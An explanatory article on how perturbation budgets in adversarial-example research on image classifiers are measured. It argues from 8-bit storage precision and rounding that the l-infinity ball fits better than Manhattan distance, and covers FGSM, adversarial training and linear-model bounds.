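# Why adversarial robustness on 8-bit inputs is measured with the l-infinity ball and not the Manhattan distance

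## Perturbations, distances and the 8-bit grid

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. A network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker adds a faint pattern to it, and the network now outputs "ostrich", although a person can hardly tell the two pictures apart. A classifier's robustness depends on how much the attacker may change the input, so a robustness figure means little without a rule for measuring change. The Manhattan distance, also called l1, is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the numbers in the image, while the l-infinity distance is the size of the largest change. Much of the work on images uses l-infinity, and an early reason was the way computers store pictures.

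### What makes an example adversarial

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a set of pictures so that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled every one of them an ostrich. They also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. On MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by searching against the particular network reduced its accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so the harm comes far more from the search than from the size of the change.

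A feature is one number in the input. The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original, feature by feature. The 2018 paper *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* defines an ε-adversarial example for an input x of class c as another input within distance ε of x that the classifier gives a label other than c.

The limit ε is needed because the attacker's task would be trivial without it. An attacker who could change the image without limit could paint a dog over the cat, and a classifier that then output "dog" would be correct. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the usual definition assumes changes that are small under the chosen distance don't alter the true class, so the classifier's answer shouldn't change either.

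A large enough ε breaks the assumption that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change every feature by up to 0.5. The attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can give that rectangle the right label for every original image. A low score at this ε would therefore provide no information about the classifier.

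One can write the assumption into the definition instead. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) counts a changed input as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong and the original label is still the most probable one for the changed input, given the true distribution of the data. This is cleaner, but for photographs nobody has that distribution, so nobody can check the condition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis in learning theory, distinguishes two standards that the usual definition runs together:

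- "Constant-in-the-ball" robustness requires the classifier to label the original correctly and to keep that label throughout the region of allowed changes.
- "Exact-in-the-ball" robustness requires it to be right at every point of the region, by that point's own true label.

The two standards coincide if the true class never changes inside the region. Otherwise, the first counts correct predictions as errors wherever the class has changed. According to the thesis, researchers have studied the first standard far more than the second, and the usual robustness scores for images also follow it, since they apply the original image's label to every perturbed copy.

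### Measuring a perturbation

Write δᵢ for the change to feature i. The three main distances between the original and the changed input are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, l2 is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and l-infinity, or the max norm, is the largest absolute change to any single feature. They belong to one family, for which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

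$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the first two distances. As p grows, the largest change swamps all the others, and in the limit only the maximum is left. The literature also uses an l0 distance, which is simply the number of features that changed. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels here, so recolouring one pixel costs 1 on their count and up to 3 on a count of features.)

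Take an input with three features, at 100, 150 and 200, and three ways of changing it:

| Change to the three features | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, +4, +4 | 3 | 12 | 6.93 | 4 |
| +7, 0, 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first and third changes are equally large in l1. In l-infinity, the first and second are equally large, and the third is larger. Under an l1 limit of 7, an attacker may make the first and third changes but not the second. Under an l-infinity limit of 4, the attacker may make the first and second but not the third.

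All the inputs within a given distance of the original form a ball, and its radius ε is the attacker's budget. Only the l2 ball is round. With three features, the l-infinity ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, because each feature may move up or down by as much as ε regardless of the others. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes this as a limit on the change to each pixel that still lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount. The l1 ball is an octahedron, two square pyramids base to base. Its features share a single budget, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others.

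With three features, the Manhattan ball is an octahedron and the l-infinity ball is a cube. At each of the octahedron's six corners, one feature moves up or down by the full radius ε and the others stay unchanged. At each of the cube's eight corners, every feature moves by ε. With n features, the octahedron's counterpart has 2n corners and the cube's has 2ⁿ. For the same radius, the Manhattan ball sits inside the round Euclidean ball, which sits inside the l-infinity ball. That comparison is somewhat artificial, since different distances need not use the same ε.

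### How a computer stores an image

An image file holds whole numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a convenient example because its format is simple. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 features. According to Krizhevsky's download page, the file stores each picture as 1,024 bytes for red, then 1,024 for green and 1,024 for blue. A byte is 8 bits and can take 256 values, from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is called a level.

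The possible stored images therefore form a finite grid of 256 to the power of 3,072 points, and a file cannot store anything between neighbouring points.

Networks compute with floating-point numbers, so software rescales the integers first. PyTorch's *ToTensor* function, for example, maps the range 0 to 255 onto 0.0 to 1.0. On this scale, adjacent levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039.

Other scales are in use, which is a nuisance for anyone comparing budgets. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, list three from published tools for the stored value i:

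- i/255 − 0.5, where a level is still 1/255
- 2i/255 − 1, where a level is 2/255
- i minus the mean value of the training images, where a level is 1

An l-infinity budget of 0.03 is between seven and eight levels if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, not quite four if they are scaled from −1 to 1, and a small fraction of one level if they are left at 0 to 255. The best-known figure in the field is easy to misread for this reason. It appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and shows the network GoogLeNet being fooled with an ε of .007, which the caption equates with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion. On a scale from 0 to 1, .007 would be nearly two levels.

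On the 0-to-1 scale, changing all 3,072 features of the CIFAR-10 image by one level gives an l-infinity distance of 0.0039, an l2 distance of about 0.22 and an l1 distance of about 12. Changing a single feature from level 0 to level 255 gives a distance of exactly 1 in all three. The faint change to the whole image is therefore about twelve times larger than the single-feature change by l1, but 255 times smaller by l-infinity.

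### Values that no file can hold

An attack on a network usually works on the rescaled numbers and treats them as continuous. Suppose a feature has the stored value 102, which is 0.4 after rescaling, and the attack raises it to 0.401, or 102.255 levels. Saving the picture requires rounding, which returns the feature to 102. Had the attack raised the feature to 0.403, or 102.765 levels, rounding would have given 103, a slightly larger change than the attack made. Rounding can alter thousands of features this way, so the network may classify the saved picture correctly again.

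Bu and colleagues distinguish the network, which takes real numbers, from the complete classifier, which takes a stored image and includes the rescaling step. A stored image is unchanged after being rescaled and converted back to integers, but an arbitrary point in the continuous space generally changes when it is converted to integers and rescaled. An attack may therefore succeed against the network and fail against the classifier that contains it. Of the 35 attack methods they examined on paper, 34 search the continuous space.

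How much this matters depends on the size of the perturbation relative to one level. The AlexNet perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues had an average distortion of about 0.0065. If that is the root-mean-square change per feature, as they define distortion for their MNIST results, it is less than two levels, so the grid is coarse by comparison.

Continuous attacks usually satisfy a weaker condition, the box constraint, which requires every changed feature to stay between 0 and 1 because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than full intensity. It excludes 1.02 but allows 0.401, which is within the grid's range but not on the grid. The constraint also removes part of the ball, since a feature already at 0 can only increase. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) points out that the smallest perturbation that changes the label is typically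 larger under this constraint.

### Where the distance enters a robustness figure

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the ball. Carlini and colleagues note that finding the true worst case is usually intractable, so an evaluation approximates it, and a better attack can only lower the figure.

Adversarial training means training a classifier on perturbed inputs that an attack finds during the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as one problem inside another:

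$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label of x, and L is the loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The inner part finds the perturbation in the allowed set S that makes the loss largest. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make that worst-case loss small on average over the data. Changing S from a cube to an octahedron changes both the training examples and what the final score measures.

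The formula does not determine S. Mądry and colleagues write that, for images, S should capture perceptual similarity. They take the l-infinity ball as a natural option and leave richer notions of similarity to future research. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best because, they argue, none perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) goes further and says that relying on a single distance is inadequate.

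The choice of distance is a modelling choice. Testers want to know whether a perturbation has changed the true class, but no formula can determine that for photographs, so they use a distance that a computer can check. The sensible distance depends on the data. For features that are only ever 0 or 1, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting the changed ones. For malware, they observe that the size of the change may not matter at all, because the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its harm. Goodfellow and colleagues justified l-infinity by the precision of the data rather than by eyesight, since an 8-bit file discards differences below 1/255.

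## The argument from limited precision

Goodfellow and colleagues made the precision argument in a few sentences, at the start of a longer explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They stated it for data in general, with 8-bit images as the example. It has four steps:

1. Features have limited precision. An 8-bit image keeps nothing finer than 1/255 of the range from black to full intensity.
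2. If a perturbation changes every feature by less than that precision, the storage discards it.
3. A classifier has no good reason to give two inputs different labels when they differ only in something the storage would discard.
4. The classifier should therefore give x and x + δ the same label whenever ‖δ‖∞ < ε, for any ε small enough that the sensor or the storage discards the change.

The argument requires every feature to change by less than ε. This limits the largest change, which is the l-infinity distance, but sets no separate limit on the sum of the changes, which is the Manhattan distance.

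Goodfellow and colleagues limit the claim to problems with well-separated classes. A toy problem in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows why they need this condition and what the argument is useful for. Each input is a square picture containing either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a if the line is vertical, and darker by a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels sorts these pictures perfectly, however small a is, without using the direction of the line.

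Suppose the pictures are 32 by 32 and a is 0.001, about a quarter of a level. Saving the pictures as 8-bit files removes the difference in brightness, which leaves the classifier with no information to use. An attacker working with real numbers can fool it by shifting every pixel by slightly more than 0.001. This is a fault in the classifier, as the precision argument implies, because it relied on a difference that 8-bit files cannot store. But if that difference defined the two classes, the third step of the argument would fail, because the true label would depend on detail that is lost in 8-bit files.

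The Manhattan size of that attack is about 1.02, slightly more than the size of turning a single pixel from black to white.

### The rounding cell is a cube

Take a stored image and add a perturbation δ. Rounding to the nearest level returns feature i to its old value if it moved by less than half a level, and takes it to a different level if it moved by more. *Walking on the Edge* (2019), a paper on attacks that round the image as they go, gives the general rule. With L possible values the step is 1/(L − 1), and the rounding error is at most half a step. For 256 values, half a step is 1/510, or about 0.00196. Apart from ties at exactly half a level, rounding restores the whole stored image if and only if

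$$\|\delta\|_\infty<\frac{1}{510}$$

The saved 8-bit file is identical to the original if and only if the perturbation changes no feature by more than half a level.

The rounding cell of a stored image is the set of real-valued inputs that round to it. The cell is therefore an l-infinity ball, a cube centred on the stored image with sides one level long, excluding any part that violates the box constraint.

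The cell is a cube because the format rounds each feature separately and uses the same step for all of them. If a format stored green more finely than red, the cell would be an oblong box. The matching condition would then set a different limit on the change in each colour, but it still wouldn't limit the sum of the changes.

No l1 (Manhattan-distance) ball matches the cube of inputs that round to the same 8-bit image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features, the largest l1 ball inside the cube has a radius of only 1/510, because an attacker may put the whole perturbation on one feature. The smallest l1 ball that contains the cube has a radius of 3,072/510, or about 6.02, because it must reach the corners, where every feature has moved by half a level.

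The Manhattan ball of radius 1/510 contains only perturbations that rounding erases, but it leaves out nearly all of them. Its volume is that of the cube of erased perturbations divided by 3,072 factorial, a number with more than 9,000 digits. The ball of radius 6.02 contains every perturbation that rounding erases, but it also lets the attacker change six features from 0 to 1. A ball with a radius between these two excludes some perturbations that rounding would erase and includes some that would survive.

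### Four perturbations compared

The mismatch is easier to see in particular cases. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) uses a convenient formula for perturbations that change s features by the same amount a:

$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}$$

The Manhattan size is a times s, so it grows with the number of features changed. The l-infinity size is a, however many features change. For a CIFAR-10 picture on the 0-to-1 scale, this gives:

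| Perturbation of a stored image | l1 | l-infinity | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature by 0.6 of a level | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | Grows to one full level |
| Four features from 0 to 1 | 4 | 1 | Remains in full |
| Every feature by 0.4 of a level | 4.82 | 0.0016 | Vanishes |
| Every feature by one level | 12.05 | 0.0039 | Remains in full |

Moving every feature by 0.4 of a level is a larger change, by Manhattan distance, than raising four features from zero to full intensity. But rounding to 8 bits erases the small shift, while the change to the four features remains. A Manhattan budget of 4.5 would let an attacker make the change to the four features but forbid the small shift, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

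Changing a single feature by 0.6 of a level is a more extreme case. This change survives rounding, yet its Manhattan size is 2,048 times smaller than that of the 0.4-level shift, which rounding removes. No cut-off on the sum can therefore separate the two correctly. Euclidean distance correctly ranks the four switched features above the 0.4-level shift (2 against 0.087), but it wrongly ranks the single-feature change below that shift. A cut-off of half a level on the largest change to any feature classifies all four cases correctly.

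The problem gets worse as pictures get larger. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. If features are scaled from 0 to 1, changing each one by 0.4 of an 8-bit level adds up to a Manhattan distance of about 236. Rounding to 8 bits erases this change, but a Manhattan budget large enough to allow it would also let an attacker switch 236 features from 0 to 1. The l-infinity condition stays at half a level for a picture of any size.

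### Half a level or a whole one

Goodfellow and colleagues describe the changes as "smaller than the precision of the features", which they give as 1/255. Taken literally, this limit is twice as large as it should be, because rounding enlarges a change of 0.7 of a level to a whole level instead of erasing it. Their formal statement avoids the error because it requires only that ε be small enough for the apparatus to discard. When a change is added to a stored image and the result is rounded to the nearest level, that limit is half a level, or 1/510.

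Some software drops the fraction instead of rounding. An increase of 0.9 levels then disappears, while a decrease of 0.01 levels lowers the stored value by a whole level. The cell is still a cube with sides one level long, but the stored image is at a corner instead of the centre.

A cube with a radius below one level contains only one 8-bit image, the original. A program that reads 8-bit files can't receive any other input from that region, so its robust accuracy there equals its ordinary accuracy, whatever network it uses. As a test, the strict version of the argument therefore constrains only a network that accepts real numbers directly. Rounding also affects attacks that must produce valid files. *Walking on the Edge* points out that it is likely to cancel a small update altogether, which wastes that step of the attack.

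When the radius reaches one level, the number of stored images in the ball jumps from 1 to as many as 3 to the power of 3,072, because each of the 3,072 features can go down one level, stay the same or go up one level.

### Changes made before the camera

So far the attacker has started from a stored image, where each feature is at the centre of its cell. Goodfellow and colleagues also mention the sensor, and the second step of their argument can fail there. The light that reaches a camera can have any value, so a feature may start anywhere in its cell, including right beside a rounding threshold. A tiny change to the scene can then push the feature across that threshold and change the stored value.

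Suppose the values are spread evenly across their cells and someone raises every feature by 0.1 of a level before the camera records the picture. The 10% of features that were less than 0.1 of a level below a threshold cross it. In a CIFAR-10-sized picture, about 307 features are recorded a full level higher and the rest don't change.

The sensor hasn't discarded this perturbation. The total change is the same on average, about 1.2 by Manhattan distance before and after rounding, but it now falls on a tenth of the features in steps ten times as large. The same goes for a linear classifier's score, which is a weighted sum of the features. Each feature rises by one level with probability 0.1, so the expected shift in the score is exactly what it would have been without rounding. (The assumption of even spread fails in solid black or fully saturated areas, where the sensor has hit the end of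 its range.)

A slightly larger budget repairs the argument. If two scenes differ by less than one level in every feature, their files differ by at most one level in every feature. Whether a feature is stored at one level or the next depends on where the threshold falls, which is a poor basis for a label. The cubes of two stored images touch exactly when the images differ by at most one level in every feature. The l-infinity ball of radius 1/255 around a stored image therefore contains exactly the files that an arbitrarily small change to some scene could have produced instead. Such a change could not switch four features from 0 to 1.

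This version requires more of the classifier than the strict one. Under this version, the label shouldn't depend on a one-level change to every feature, even though the file stores that change and a program can detect it. The GoogLeNet demonstration fits this version better, since its ε matches the smallest bit of the encoding, which is the smallest change a file can store.

### From one level to eight, and to 0.25

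Either version of the argument supports a perturbation budget of about one level, but most tests use far more. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) gives 8 on the 0-to-255 scale as the common choice and justifies it by saying that people can hardly see the perturbation. That claim needs evidence from human observers. Limited precision does not justify the choice, since an 8-bit file can record an 8-level change.

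One could try to stretch the precision argument to a coarser file. A 4-bit image has 16 values per feature, spaced 17 of the usual 8-bit levels apart, so rounding to 4 bits erases changes of up to 8.5 levels, just enough to cover a budget of 8. *Feature Squeezing* shows sample images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at depths from 8 bits down to 1, and a reader who finds the 4-bit ones easy to recognise may feel that a classifier shouldn't need the other 4 bits.

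But the attacker starts from an 8-bit picture, and most of its features don't lie at the centre of a 4-bit cell. If they are spread evenly over the 17 possible positions, raising each by 8 levels pushes 8 out of 17, or about 47%, over a threshold. The stretched argument holds only for pictures that had 4-bit precision to begin with.

MNIST is close to such a case, with even lower precision. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on it, nearly 64 levels, and raised the error rate of a simple linear (softmax) classifier to 99.9% and that of a more powerful network to 89.4%. They explain in a footnote that although MNIST pixels take values between 0 and 1, the images are essentially binary, with each pixel meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink". They conclude that a classifier should handle perturbations in a range of width 0.5, or up to 0.25 either way, and add that people read the perturbed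 digits without difficulty.

The precision argument also applies with one bit in place of eight. A blank pixel can rise no higher than 0.25 and a fully inked one can fall no lower than 0.75, so a threshold at 0.5 recovers both. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes can cross the threshold.

The case against the Manhattan distance also applies to MNIST. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing each by 0.25 gives a Manhattan distance of 196. An attacker with that budget could instead turn 196 pixels, a quarter of the image, fully on or off, which is more than enough to redraw the digit. So there is a fair argument for using the l-infinity ball with a budget of 0.25 on nearly binary images.

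No such substitute applies to colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues report an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with an ε of .1, but give no separate reason for choosing that ε. It doesn't translate directly into levels either, because they preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Elsewhere they mention "the ε associated with the precision of our features" just before reporting MNIST results at .25, which makes the two justifications easy to confuse. Fawzi and colleagues are more exact. Their table of choices made by different papers says that the image's precision determines the threshold in theory, but that the threshold is larger in practice.

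Teaching material can present the rule without the original reason. *Adversarial examples*, a set of slides for a 2025 course, states the l-infinity limit and then treats the choice of ε as a separate question.

### Does the number of changed pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the l-infinity distance a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". They accept that digital devices ignore small enough changes, but point out that how people perceive a perturbation also depends on how many pixels it affects. For example, changing only the top left pixel by ε looks different to people from changing every pixel by ε, but both perturbations have the same l-infinity size. Tanay and Griffin suggest that l1 or l2 might be better suited.

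The objection fails when every pixel changes by less than half an 8-bit level. Rounding then erases both the change in the corner and the change to the whole image, so a viewer of the saved picture sees neither, and it is right for the l-infinity norm to give them the same size. Calling the l-infinity ball arbitrary also seems too strong here, because the file format fixes both its shape and its radius.

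The objection is a good one when features change by 8 levels. Both changes remain after rounding to 8 bits, and by Manhattan distance the change to the whole image is 3,072 times as large as the change to one feature. Limited precision is not a reason to ignore that difference.

It doesn't follow that the Manhattan distance is the better measure. A Manhattan budget of 12.05 allows a one-level change to every feature of a CIFAR-10 image, but it also allows twelve features to change from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks the number of changed pixels matters may still doubt that a faint haze and a few bright specks should get nearly the same score. Calculating distances can't settle this, because it depends on what people see.

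Tanay and Griffin themselves attach little weight to the point. They say it matters in practice mainly for the direction in which to search for adversarial examples. With l2 they move the image along the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest, whereas the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each of the gradient's components.

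### Is the comparison between norms fair?

Fawzi and colleagues take a more general approach in their paper's appendix. They want a norm and a threshold that together define a region in which the true class never changes, and they treat every choice in the literature, including their own, as a proxy for that ideal pair. They use the l2 distance with a threshold of one tenth of the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the opposite class. They assume, rather than derive, that a tenth is small enough.

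They then examine an argument for l-infinity that Goodfellow had made in a 2015 talk. Goodfellow (2016) used the same figures in later lecture slides, which show three perturbations of a digit, each with an l2 size of 3.96. One changes the true class, one is random and doesn't change the class, and one makes the digit unrecognizable. Goodfellow notes on the slide that 3.96 is small and that "We typically use 7!". The 7 is the l2 size of a perturbation that changes each of the 784 pixels by ε = 0.25, since 0.25 × √784 = 7.

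According to Fawzi and colleagues' account of the talk, an l2 ball of radius 3.96 around an image of a 3 also contains a natural 7, so it isn't a valid region. Dividing 3.96 by √784 gives an l-infinity budget of about 0.14, and the cube with that radius excludes the 7. Goodfellow concluded that l-infinity was the better choice.

Fawzi and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair because the two regions differ in size. The cube of radius 0.14 lies entirely inside the l2 ball of radius 3.96 and fills a vanishing share of its volume in high dimensions, so the ball naturally contains more troublesome images. They propose comparing regions of equal volume. With many features, this means multiplying the l2 radius by about 0.48 or roughly doubling the l-infinity budget, from 0.14 to about 0.3. They expect that l-infinity may still block the change of class on MNIST and think it is probably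 the better choice there.

They give a counterexample for other images. In a made-up task of telling sports balls apart, the pictures are mostly white and light grey (around 0.9), and any two differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball therefore contains the football and even an umbrella, which belongs to neither class. The l2 ball of equal volume excludes both. They conclude that no norm suits every application.

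The counterexample shows that l-infinity is not always the right distance, but it does not refute the precision argument, because the difference of 0.11 between its pictures is about 28 levels, which an 8-bit file can easily record. Refuting the argument would require two classes whose pictures differ by less than one level in every pixel, and the condition of well-separated classes excludes that. The counterexample does give a reason not to assume that a distance justified at one level is also justified at 28. The same failure would occur at 8 levels in a low-contrast task with differences that small.

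Matching volumes doesn't make the Manhattan distance suitable at the scale of one level either. For a CIFAR-10 picture with features scaled to [0, 1], the l1 ball with the same volume as the rounding cell has a radius of about 2.22. An attacker limited to this ball can switch two features from 0 to 1, which survives rounding, but can't move every feature by 0.2 of a level, even though rounding would remove that change.

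## What can be derived about each distance

A linear score multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

A linear classifier outputs one label if its score is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Image networks are much more complicated, but for a linear score one can work out by hand how far a perturbation within any given budget can move the score. The result for the Manhattan distance is very different from the result for l-infinity.

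### How far a budget can move a linear score

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others. The attacker therefore raises every feature that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by ε. Each feature adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

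Under a Manhattan budget the features share ε. A unit of change to feature i moves the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\max_i|w_i|$$

When a perturbation to a linear model's input is limited in l-infinity norm, the largest change it can make to the output is proportional to the l1 norm of the weights. With an l1 limit, the largest change is proportional to their l-infinity norm. These two norms are called dual. In general, the lp and lq norms are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l2 is its own dual.

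If a linear model has 3,072 weights, one for each feature of a CIFAR-10 image, all of size 0.01, then a budget of 1/255 can move the score by up to 3,072 × 0.01/255, or about 0.12, under l-infinity, but only by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, under l1. The l-infinity change is larger by a factor of exactly 3,072, the number of features.

Much of that gap comes from using the same ε for both distances. A one-level change to the whole image has a Manhattan size of about 12.05, and an attacker with a Manhattan budget of 12.05 can also move the score by 0.12. If the weights are unequal, this attacker can do better. For example, if half the weights are 0.02 and the rest are zero, the l-infinity attacker still moves the score by 0.12, but the Manhattan attacker moves it by 0.24 by changing only inputs with nonzero weights. So l-infinity attacks aren't stronger in general. The formulas show that damage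 depends on the total of the weights under l-infinity and on the largest weight under the Manhattan distance.

Both formulas ignore the box constraint, which can lower either maximum. For example, the constraint prevents any feature from changing by more than 1, so a Manhattan budget larger than 1 cannot all go to one feature.

### Why the number of features matters

Goodfellow and colleagues used the l-infinity calculation to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the n weights have an average size of m, the score moves by εmn. The l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε as n increases, but its effect on the score can grow in proportion to n. Many changes too small to notice can add up to one large change in the output. They compared this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when other signals in the image are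 far stronger.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. With weights of 0.01, an l-infinity budget of one level can move the score by about 5.9, compared with 0.12 for CIFAR-10. An l1 budget of one level can move it by 0.00004 at either picture size.

The score may also vary more as n grows, which would make a larger shift matter less. Suppose every feature takes one of the 256 levels at random, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the score then grows only with the square root of n, because the features' random variations partly cancel. It is about 0.16 for the CIFAR-10-sized picture and 1.12 for the larger one, so the one-level attack moves the score by 0.75 standard deviations in the small picture and by 5.25 in the large one.

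If the large picture is instead made by repeating each pixel of the small one in a 7-by-7 block, it still has 150,528 features, but the copies all rise and fall together. The attack moves the score 49 times as far as it does on the small picture, but the score's ordinary variation is also 49 times as large, so the ratio stays at 0.75. The effect therefore depends on how independently the features vary as well as on how many there are. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, object to the linear explanation more broadly. They call it informal and cite Tanay and Griffin for the claim that high-dimensional sums of this kind are neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial images.

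### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network isn't linear, but over a small enough region one can approximate its loss by a linear function. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases, and it takes the place of the weights:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla L(x)\cdot\delta$$

The best perturbation within an l-infinity budget follows from the linear case:

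$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))$$

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, then raises each feature by ε if its gradient component is positive and lowers it by ε if the component is negative. The size of a component doesn't matter, because under an l-infinity limit, moving one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If no component is zero, the perturbed input is at a corner of the l-infinity cube. If ε is a whole number of levels and the original is a stored 8-bit image, the perturbed input is also on the 8-bit grid, except for features pushed past the end of the range.

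The same reasoning gives different attacks for the other distances. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) lists an l2 step proportional to the gradient and an l1 step that changes only the feature with the largest gradient component. A Manhattan limit of 1 sounds small, but it could therefore let the attack change one feature from black to full intensity. A linear approximation is hard to trust over so large a change.

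For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the method needs no approximation and finds the most damaging perturbation in the cube. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25. They add that a person wouldn't readily connect the perturbation with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

The single step is often too crude for deep networks. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out that it works only if the gradient at the original image predicts how the network behaves in the surrounding region. They strongly discourage using it to test defences. They prefer projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time and moves the image back into the ball whenever it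 leaves.

The linear calculation also shows why random noise has so little effect. If each feature goes up or down by ε at random, the expected change in the score is zero, and the typical change is ε times the l2 norm of the weights. With 3,072 weights of 0.01 and an ε of one level, the typical change is about 0.002, roughly 1/55 of the attacker's 0.12. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) derives the same combination of weakness to attacks and resistance to random noise from a simple model of high-dimensional data, and also reports it in trained image networks.

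Goodfellow and colleagues found that noise is also a poor substitute for an attack in training. Adversarial training cut their MNIST network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate was 86.2% when they instead trained it on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew the noise uniformly between −ε and +ε.

### Training pushes the weights in opposite directions

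Since the worst case has a formula, one can write down adversarial training for logistic regression without running an attack. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let b be a constant that sets the threshold, and let ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is small when z is very negative. Ordinary training makes ζ(−y(w·x + b)) small on average. Training against an l-infinity attacker adds the worst possible damage:

$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

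For a Manhattan attacker, the largest single weight replaces the total:

$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

Every non-zero weight increases the damage an l-infinity attacker can do, so the classifier should rely on a few informative features and set the other weights to zero. The damage from a Manhattan attacker depends only on the largest weight, so in that case the classifier should spread its reliance over as many features as it can.

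The l-infinity version resembles L1 weight decay, which penalises the total size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the damage term in adversarial training is inside ζ, so it nearly disappears once the classifier is confident enough, whereas weight decay keeps penalising the weights. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25, while a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set.

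### Two classifiers with opposite weaknesses

Two extreme linear classifiers show how much the distances can differ. Both receive colour images of 224 by 224 pixels in which every feature takes one of the 256 levels at random. Such images look like static, but using them makes it possible to calculate exactly how many lie near a classifier's threshold.

The sum classifier adds up all 150,528 features and outputs one label if the total is below 75,264, half the maximum, and the other label otherwise. Each feature has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the total has a standard deviation of about 112. Raising every feature by one level, except the roughly one in 256 already at the maximum, adds about 588 to the total, or about 5.2 standard deviations. This moves all but about one in six million of the images in the lower class over the threshold.

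A Manhattan budget of 12 can change the total by at most 12, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, so it flips only the images already that close to the threshold, about 8.5% of a class. But 12 is a small budget for an image this large. The one-level change has a Manhattan size of 590, and an l1 attacker with a budget of 590 could do just as much harm.

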